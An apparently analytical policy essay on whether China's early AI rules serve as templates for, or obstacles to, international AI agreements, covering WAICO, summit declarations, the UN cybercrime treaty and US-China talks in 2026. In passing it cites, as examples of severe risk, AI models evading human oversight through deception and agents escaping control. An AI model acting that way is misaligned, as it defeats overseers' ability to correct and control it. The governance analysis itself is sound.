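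Kazakhstan's law also requires machine-readable marks, and its bans on social scoring and on reading emotions without consent resemble the EU's list of prohibited practices. The evidence suggests that both countries' authoritarian governments took more from the EU than from China.

Lawmakers in all these places may have got the idea of hidden marks from the same engineers rather than from one another's laws. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a coalition in 2021 to develop a standard for recording where a picture or video came from, and the G7 code of October 2023 encouraged developers to use such methods. Visible labels are older, since both California and China had rules on them in 2019.

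China's filing duty has spread even less. Vietnam requires providers to notify its science ministry of systems in the two higher risk classes, which is closer to the EU's public register of high-risk systems than to China's filing. The Chinese test for who must file, "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", has no counterpart in the Vietnamese, Kazakh or EU laws. Russia's check of certain models against traditional values is closer in purpose to China's content test, but its wording comes from Russian policy, including a decree on those values that Putin signed in November 2022.

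Vietnam followed China more closely on cybersecurity. Its 2018 Cybersecurity Law, like China's of 2017, requires some companies to store data inside the country. Vietnamese officials may therefore borrow from China on how to control networks and from the EU on how to classify products. If so, an AI law drafted mainly to attract investment would resemble the EU's even if its drafters shared China's views on political speech.

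### China's proposals since 2023

China offered other countries a short statement of principles rather than offering its domestic rules directly. Xi Jinping announced the statement, called the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, two months after the Interim Measures took effect, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme. The initiative calls for people to keep control of AI, opposes exclusive blocs, and asks companies to obey the laws of the countries where they offer AI. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs.

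Some of this vocabulary comes from Chinese law. The Interim Measures call for supervision by category and level (分类分级), meaning stricter treatment for riskier services. The initiative uses the same phrase, which had already appeared in China's 2021 data security law. But the phrase is vague enough to describe the EU's risk classes too, so another government could endorse it without adopting Chinese rules.

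In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted and China co-sponsored. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states co-sponsored the Chinese resolution. Its appeal was mainly practical, and it included little about what chatbots may say.

*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) followed on 26 July 2025, at Shanghai's annual AI conference. It opens by calling AI "an international public good". Its 13 points range from data centres and energy to safety testing, and include a proposal that countries write standards together through existing international bodies. The plan again uses the language of categories and levels. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation that became WAICO, and Xi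 promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

Regional groups have taken up parts of this programme. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India and the Central Asian states, agreed to coordinate governance rules and technical standards for AI. The passage, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, begins with respect for national sovereignty, which lets each member ignore the parts it opposes.

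### A proposed standard for generative AI

Technical standards may be a more promising route. On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country was leading the drafting of what it called the first international standard on governing generative AI, People's Daily Online reported the next day. It added that China was also leading work on 29 foundational international AI standards, in areas such as data governance and security, and on 49 for industries such as manufacturing.

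The proposal's subject is systemic risk, a term the EU applies to the most capable models. If the draft keeps to that subject, China's first international standard on generative AI will leave out most of what distinguishes its domestic testing standard. A proposal to test chatbots for "harm to the national image" would have had little chance of being accepted.

A national delegation that leads a draft chooses its structure and first wording, but it can't adopt the standard alone. If this standard goes through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), two thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Each country has one vote. China lost such a ballot in 2006, when ISO members rejected WAPI, a Chinese security method for wireless networks, and accepted an American-backed one.

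China's labels could spread more easily than its tests. Any foreign platform that wants to recognise pictures made with Chinese tools has a reason to read the hidden marks in those pictures, and can do so without accepting any Chinese rule on content.

### WAICO

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in the city. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is outside the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023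 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. Each member has one vote in the council. Anna Sytnik writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority, and that the organisation deals only with civilian uses of AI.

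These look like the powers of a forum. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that membership would place no "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development and would not affect its cooperation with others. It listed three priorities: training and research for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Nothing described in these accounts would require members to test chatbots, register models or label images.

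The list of 29 founders in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, by the Indian exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi, matches the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The table sorts the founders roughly by V-Dem's recent ratings.

| Regime type | Number | Founding members |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | 21 | Algeria, Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo, Cuba, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |
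| Near the line between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy | 4 | Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Zambia |
| Democratic | 4 | Brazil, Lesotho, Senegal, South Africa |

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Of the eight, only Dominica is clearly a democracy. By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported. China was the first to ratify, and Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet.

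About three quarters of the 37 named signatories are authoritarian, slightly more than the two thirds needed to win a vote. If they all ratified and all agreed, they could outvote the democracies on any question. That is unlikely to happen often, because Kazakhstan and Vietnam have written AI laws that look more European than Chinese, and few of the others have written any.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every EU member stayed out. India was the only one of the five original BRICS states not to sign. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that security concerns and India's international alignments may explain this, and warns that staying out could reduce India's influence over AI rules. Regime type explains only part of the pattern, because the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are also missing from the named signatories.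 All three have close technology ties with the United States, which may have mattered more than regime type. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand did not sign there either. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) puts official attendance at 102 countries and international organisations.

The organisation offered many of its members something other bodies had not. Ten of the 29 founders are African and twelve are Asian, whereas Schwab and colleagues note that no state from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to Caixin Global, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. This is the strongest evidence for the first-mover argument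 in China's case. If officials from dozens of countries learn AI regulation in Shanghai, Chinese categories may seem natural to them when they draft laws in the 2030s.

### The UN cybercrime convention

Russia has already taken an authoritarian draft through the United Nations to a signed treaty. It objected to the Budapest Convention, which it never joined. One article of that convention lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if a person entitled to disclose the data consents. Russia called this a breach of sovereignty. In 2017 it circulated a draft for a global convention, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a negotiating committee. China supported the proposal, and the United States and the EU opposed it.

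In May 2021 the General Assembly accepted a Brazilian amendment under which the negotiating committee would need a two-thirds majority on matters of substance if consensus failed. The 2019 coalition had won only 57 percent of the votes cast for or against, which was enough to start the negotiations but not to push its text through alone.

Russia submitted a full draft in July 2021 that went far beyond hacking and fraud. It would have required states to criminalise online incitement to subversive activities, extremism and the rehabilitation of Nazism. China later proposed an offence of spreading false information. Talks opened in New York in February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and continued through several sessions under an Algerian chair.

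The text that the committee agreed on 8 August 2024 contains none of those offences. Most of its 11 crimes are familiar, such as illegal access, interception, fraud and child sexual abuse material, though a newer one covers sharing intimate images without consent. Many of the definitions closely follow the Budapest Convention. Democracies also obtained a provision that bars interpreting the treaty to permit the suppression of human rights, including free expression. In the last days of negotiations, Iran requested a vote to delete that provision and lost, 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions.

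The sponsors still gained a UN treaty on the subject, with a conference in which every party has a vote, as an alternative to one that European states had written. Governments can also use it to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Russia's offence of spreading "false information" about its army easily qualifies. A state can refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it believes the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. Human rights groups and many technology companies opposed the treaty anyway, because it leaves these decisions to each government.

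The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 24 December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. They included Russia, China and Vietnam, but also Britain, Australia, the EU and several of its members. The United States had joined the consensus but did not sign, saying it was still reviewing the text. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

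This precedent partly supports the template view for AI. The state that proposed the treaty chose the subject and the forum, but the template for much of the wording was the Budapest Convention, which democracies had written two decades earlier and already used in their own law. An AI treaty negotiated in the same way might draw on the EU's AI Act more than on China's Interim Measures, even if China proposed it. WAICO avoids that risk for China because the governments most likely to rewrite a Chinese draft are not members, but its decisions therefore won't bind them.

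Russia and China may yet recover some of what they lost in the cybercrime talks. The resolution that adopted the convention also directed the committee to negotiate a protocol on additional offences, starting two years later. Once the convention has at least 60 parties, they can consider such a protocol and, if they fail to reach consensus, adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

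## The view that early rules obstruct international agreement

Democracies got a cybercrime treaty they could accept by removing the offences that punished political speech. Doing the same for AI may be harder because China already has rules on political content in force, an agency to run them, and companies that have built products around them. On this view, China's early start made an international agreement less likely.

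### How a domestic rule could block a treaty

If the United States and China each tested their own chatbots for safety and accepted the other's results, as governments already do for some medicines and electrical goods, a Chinese certificate would mean that a chatbot such as Lantern had passed a test covering 31 risks. The first risk on the list is violating core socialist values. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". An elected government would struggle to defend a treaty that accepted such a test as proof of safety.

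China could offer to certify only risks unrelated to content, but its early rules make that harder. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on AI largely because it already regulated online content, so it has a reason to resist any definition of safety that leaves content out. By October 2026 it had accepted filings from more than 1,200 services. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had also contributed to the testing standard.

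Governments that can't agree on a definition may then build separate institutions with others that share theirs. China has WAICO, and the G7 has a code of conduct for AI developers. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which sees two divergent paths, one through WAICO and the other through American export controls and small groups of allies. The institute plainly prefers the Chinese path. But only one of the five differences it lists, "digital civilisation pluralism" against the export of a single standard, comes close to concerning speech. The others concern who makes the rules, open-source models, supply chains and military security.

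### The two meanings of *anquan*

English separates safety, which is mostly protection from accidents, from security, which is protection from enemies. Chinese uses 安全 (*anquan*) for both, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). China's National Security Law of 2015 also defines national security broadly and makes political security, which includes the party's hold on power, the foundation of national security. An official who writes about AI *anquan* may therefore mean that a model won't help build a bioweapon, that hackers can't steal it, or that it won't undermine the party.

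Translation can hide disagreement over whether political stability is part of safety. The UN General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The Chinese title uses *anquan* for "safe" and a word meaning "reliable" (可靠) for "secure". Each government could support its own reading without settling the question.

The disagreement becomes obvious once a text lists the dangers. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a UN code of conduct for "information security". Western governments preferred the term "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks and data from attack. The proposed code would also have committed states to curb information that incites secessionism or undermines another country's political and social stability. The United States opposed it, and the General Assembly never adopted it. The proposal came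 more than a decade before the Deep Synthesis Provisions, so China's early AI rules can't have caused the disagreement, though they may have hardened it.

Researchers disagree about how much the two meanings now overlap. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found a "strong similarity" between the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024 and foreign developers' commitments on catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replies that the signatories already knew about the content standard, first issued in February 2024, and would have read "AI safety and security" with that standard in mind.

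Both can be right because the Chinese documents contain both meanings. TC260, the committee behind the chatbot tests, also publishes a broader AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the second version, from September 2025, keeps the party's focus on "information content risks" but also responds to recent advances in AI, with sections on the misuse of open-source models and on loss of control. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* reports that national plans for technical standards now also refer explicitly to frontier risks.

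The meaning of the English word "safety" is not fixed either. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Allen, Attrill and Ryan instead argue in *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* that the term should be widened to cover the use of AI to centralise power and normalise surveillance. If democracies used that definition in negotiations, some of China's practices would count as safety failures, and a common definition would be even harder to agree on.

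### Drezner's theory of common rules

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the outcome of such disputes depends mainly on the great powers, meaning jurisdictions whose markets are so large that foreign companies adapt to their rules. In 2007 these were the United States and the EU, and Drezner has since added China. Each gains from common rules but wants them to be close to its own, because changing domestic rules is costly.

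Suppose two governments' rules are at 0 and 10 on a scale, and each government would gain 6 from a common rule but lose 1 for every step it moves from its own. Each will move up to six steps, so both would accept any rule between 4 and 6. Now suppose the second government has spent years building agencies and procedures around its rule, so that it loses 2 per step. It will move only three steps, to 7, while the first still won't go beyond 6, so no deal is possible. An early rule could therefore prevent an agreement that would otherwise have happened. A constitution can have the same effect by forbidding a government to move at all.

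The theory then combines the great powers' positions with those of everyone else, as Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007) explains.

| Great powers | Other states | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly go along | Common standards that work | Management of internet domain names |
| Agree | Resist | "Club" standards, set by a small group that presses others to follow | Rules against money laundering |
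| Disagree | Line up behind one power or another | Rival standards | Genetically modified food |
| Disagree | Divided in many ways | "Sham" standards, which nobody can enforce | Online content |

The theory predicts that attempts to agree on content rules will fail. The First Amendment stops the United States from moving towards China's political tests, and the Communist Party won't give them up. Drezner reached this conclusion about online content 15 years before ChatGPT's release, and classed Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on free expression, as a sham standard. The Internet Governance Project's post criticises much of the book but concedes that he was right about Article 19's effectiveness. Rival standards are less likely than sham ones, because each side would need followers, and even Kazakhstan and Vietnam took more from the EU's AI law than from China's. Labels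 are an exception because a company can change the format of its hidden marks cheaply, so a common standard is possible even among governments that disagree about what chatbots may say.

Frontier safety rules look easier to agree on. Neither the United States nor China has a national statute on dangerous capabilities, so neither would have much law to change. Each would also benefit if the other's companies did not release a model that helped terrorists make a virus. The EU is the only great power with binding duties of this kind, and its early rules could even attract the others because the text is already worked out.

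But having to change its laws is only one drawback of an agreement for a government. A government that fears losing the AI race will see any delay to its own companies as a loss, whatever its existing laws. Abiri argues that this fear has already reduced international coordination on AI to "toothless declarations of principle". If so, Drezner's theory predicts sham standards for frontier risks too, for reasons unrelated to censorship.

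### Who signed what

| Text or vote | China | United States | Wording on content or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Frontier risks; brief mentions of deceptive content and disinformation |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | No | Yes | Tests for national security, safety and societal risks |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Yes | Yes, as its author | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; encourages labelling |
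| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | No | Yes | "Democratic values", the rule of law, human rights |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Thresholds for severe risks |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Yes, as its author | Yes | Help for developing countries |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | "Information integrity" |
| UN vote on a scientific panel, February 2026 | Yes | No | Scientific assessment only |
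| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Nothing on content |

The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence against the view that early rules obstruct international agreement. China joined it less than three months after the Interim Measures took effect, alongside the United States, the EU and 26 other countries. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, concentrates on misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It allows states to classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China could sign and keep its own list of 31 risks.

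The language of rights has not kept China away either. The Bletchley text refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms. After the Paris summit, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported that the signatories wanted AI to be "human rights-based" (*Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit*, 2025). Chinese diplomats interpret such phrases in their own way, and China's submissions to the UN treat development as a fundamental human right.

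However, none of the signed texts obliges a government to change a law, and a pessimist can fairly argue that states with different ideas of what safety means will sign almost anything that leaves the word undefined.

### Refusals in Washington and London

The Paris statement of February 2025 had 61 signatories, including China, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States and Britain refused to sign. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain was complaining that the text was too weak, and its complaint had nothing to do with Chinese content rules.

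Vice President Vance's main complaint in his Paris speech was that there was too much regulation, as DW (2025) reported. He also attacked authoritarian governments for using AI to create propaganda, and promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. So China's information controls were at least part of the American argument. But the document did not mention them. Its only promise on the subject was to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", a phrase that American conservatives also associate with European rules on social media.

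The New Delhi summit a year later produced a declaration with 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). If Washington had refused the Paris text because of China's signature or its censorship, it should have refused this one too. The difference was in the subject. The New Delhi text is about spreading AI and its economic benefits, and it describes its initiatives as voluntary or non-binding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

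The American objection to the UN was similar. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research and cannot prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, including China, Russia and most American allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. An administration that rejects even a scientific panel is objecting to the institution, and would presumably have done so even if China had not regulated generative AI.

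### Refusals in Beijing

China's absence from some agreements comes closer to supporting this view, but most of these cases fit it badly. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to collaborate with companies on testing new models (UK government, 2023). The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 and undertook in it to promote "democratic values" (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). These were groups of American allies and close partners, so China may never have been able to join.

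China did have a choice the next day, when its officials attended the ministers' session in Seoul but did not join the statement that 27 other countries and the EU agreed, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers who joined promised to work out when a model poses a "severe risk". The Independent's examples were a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight through deception.

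China's refusal matters most for frontier safety rules, but political content is an unlikely reason for it, because the subject had little to do with censorship. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda among the signatories, and all three restrict political speech. Brazil and Ireland, two democracies that had joined the Bletchley Declaration, were also missing. China's reasons are unclear. It may have disliked setting common thresholds in a process that Britain had started and American companies dominated, which would fit the obstacle view's claim about rival blocs.

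Several Chinese institutions then tried to close the institutional gap by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It gives foreign researchers a partner other than the CAC, which weakens the argument that early rules leave them only a censor to deal with.

The obstacle view best fits cases where democracies rejected texts that would themselves have regulated speech, such as the 2011 code and the false-information offence that China proposed in the cybercrime talks. Democracies' absence from WAICO is weaker evidence, because its founders have not announced any duty to control content.

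### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, governments failed to start treaty negotiations on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Neither content nor the early AI laws were relevant to those talks. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* notes that the most far-reaching civil frameworks exclude military uses. The talks therefore show that governments can fail to agree even when no domestic AI rule stands in the way.

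The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great power, proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

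*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened. (Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.) By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" replaced the protocol, though few delegates knew what the term meant. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Experts now have until 2028 to produce a text, and states will decide only then whether it is binding.

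Russia resisted by raising procedural objections and arguing that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States also resisted, preferring voluntary norms. It proposed taking five years to settle a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were at least looking for a compromise, while the Russians were filibustering. Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement.

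China and Iran, by contrast, said they supported or were open to a new protocol. China's position deserves some scepticism. Since 2018 it has favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that a ban would affect few real systems. A government also risks little by supporting a treaty that others are certain to block. Even so, countries in Geneva did not divide by regime type. The two most determined opponents were an electoral autocracy and a democracy, and both build such weapons.

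ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the outcome to military powers that want more freedom to act. Governments could resist frontier safety rules for the same reason, since the most capable models also have military uses. The voting rule also mattered, because Russia could not have vetoed the mandate under the two-thirds rule that applied to the cybercrime treaty, although it could then have ignored the result.

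### Leaving content out

The main reply to the view that early rules obstruct agreement is that negotiators can agree about bioweapons without agreeing about political speech. The institute that described two divergent paths also listed six areas where cooperation remains feasible, starting with extreme risks such as models that help make biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute has already excluded freedom of speech from its work. Governments could also avoid the ambiguity of *anquan* by naming each danger they want companies to test for instead of referring to "safe AI".

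The New Delhi declaration shows the limit of this reply. Its drafters left out rules on content, the subject on which China and the democracies disagree most, and 92 governments and organisations endorsed it. The text recognises the importance of security in AI systems and recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", but it does not mention frontier risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. Leaving out content was not enough to produce an agreement on frontier safety, because India, the host, wanted to talk about access to AI and the United States rejected binding rules.

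Disputes over content can also return through an agreement's list of dangers. The Bletchley signatories were concerned that frontier systems may "amplify risks such as disinformation", and many Western researchers would want any frontier safety rule to include a test for mass-produced propaganda. The CAC would gladly agree to a test for disinformation, but it would also fail a model for reporting accurately on detention camps in Xinjiang. A treaty that included the test would therefore need either a definition of disinformation that both governments accept or a clause letting each government use its own. Drezner's theory predicts the second, which would make the test a sham standard.

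## What domestic rules allow the United States and China to promise each other

A government can promise to keep dangerous AI models off the market only if it can make its own companies comply. Suppose the United States and China agreed only that neither would allow the release of a model that helps terrorists make a virus. Each government would need access to models before release, and ideally during training. It would also need the power to test them, block the release of any that fail, and make companies report accidents.

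People who expect early rules to become templates can point out that China already has an agency (the CAC), a register and a testing routine. Those who see the rules as an obstacle can reply that China built all three to control content. The table compares what each government could use in an agreement.

| Power | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| See a model during training | No duty under the AI rules, which exempt research | No federal duty; California receives summaries of risks from internal use |
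| See a model before release | Filing, for public services that can sway opinion | Voluntary access, up to 30 days before release |
| Test it | Required tests, mostly of content | Voluntary federal tests; California makes developers publish their own methods |
| Stop it | CAC can withhold a filing or suspend a service | Export controls; no general power |
| Compel incident reports | Cybersecurity incidents, within hours | Critical safety incidents in California, within 15 days |

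### What the CAC can do

Filing lets the CAC examine most Chinese chatbots early, but a company would not have to file a model it used only in its own laboratories, even one trained to design proteins or write its own successor. The register could therefore list well over a thousand services and still omit the most dangerous model in the country.

Testing has a similar gap, since none of the standard's 31 risks concerns a model's skill at making weapons or evading its developers. A company that can write 2,000 questions on politics and discrimination could easily add some on virology. But the standard mainly checks what a model says or refuses to say, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities must measure what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The difference matters a great deal in China, where leading companies let anyone download their models. A terrorist group might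 retrain such a model to drop its refusals about pathogens, much as Perplexity retrained R1 to drop its political refusals.

The strongest power of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is to stop a service, by not accepting its filing or by ordering its suspension. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Chinese officials also have powers outside the country's AI rules. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the party has committees inside many large companies. China's leaders could almost certainly inspect a laboratory if they wanted to. These powers are less useful in a negotiation, because the United States cannot tell when Beijing uses them.

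### Framework 3.0 and what is binding

TC260, the committee behind the chatbot tests, wrote China's most detailed official text on loss of control, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the CAC's guidance. The government issued it on 14 September at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

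In the preface, the committee describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". It warns that AI makes cyberattacks more automated and larger, and that risks can spread from computer networks to the physical world. It also sees signs that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and asks people to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The framework makes "preventing loss of control" one of its five principles and includes a separate appendix on managing AI agents, 14 pages long in the English version.

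This differs greatly from the list of 31 risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the American company Anthropic warn about. But the same committee calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, and the framework is guidance, so a company that ignores the appendix on agents does not break the law.

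However, this committee's guidance can gain force through the filing process, as its 2024 testing document did. The CAC could give the agent appendix similar force by asking for a report on loss of control in each filing. The appendix would still cover only public services unless the CAC also narrowed the research exemption.

The international standard on generative AI that China announced in November 2026 is still a draft, and even when finished it would be voluntary until a law or contract referred to it.

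Chinese courts may put more pressure on companies that build agents. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court on liability for AI. For software, a victim must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous. A company whose agent escaped could therefore have to pay for the damage, but this liability does not let the government examine the model beforehand.

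### What American governments can do

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is in some respects closer to what an agreement on advanced AI would need than anything in Chinese law. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

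Unlike the Interim Measures, SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million.

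California cannot do much with what it learns under SB 53. The law sets no test that a model must pass and gives the state no power to block a release. California also cannot make a treaty with China.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but calls the result a licensing system in practice.

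Export controls are an odd tool for regulating AI safety. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign national. The act does not cover a model that only Americans use, and it sets no safety standard for developers to meet. Congress also exempted decisions under the act from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, which gives them unusually strong protection from judges. The department could therefore act about as freely in June as the Cyberspace Administration of China does, although an American company could still bring a constitutional claim.

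The United States can therefore stop a model without an AI statute. Companies are also less free to refuse voluntary access once they have seen what can happen to a competitor. But the government has no published rule. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still declining to release details in early November. A Chinese negotiator would have struggled to find in writing what American companies had to do before releasing a model.

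Neither country's laws fit an agreement on advanced AI very well. China has compulsory tests and a register, but they mostly cover content and services offered to the public. In the United States, a state law addresses the dangers such an agreement would cover, but the federal government can act on them mainly through pressure. China's early start on regulation seems to have helped with procedures and staffing, but much less with deciding which models to examine.

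### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nearly nine years. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety.

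AI was a minor subject at the May summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that neither government's account explicitly mentioned the wider contest over technology. But one contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argues that Chinese officials feared American companies would build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That fear gave them a reason, unrelated to rules on what chatbots may say, to support shared practices on misuse and crisis communication.

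On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The discussion did not cover export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry later described the exchange, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

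Trade negotiators handled the talks. The agencies that know most about AI rules, the CAC in China and the Commerce Department's testing centre in the United States, did not lead them. This does not fit the obstacle view, under which an agency devoted to policing speech should have shaped or blocked the talks. The choice of trade negotiators may also mean that nobody in charge had the authority to change a domestic AI rule.

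Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for incidents. The two governments described this in different words.

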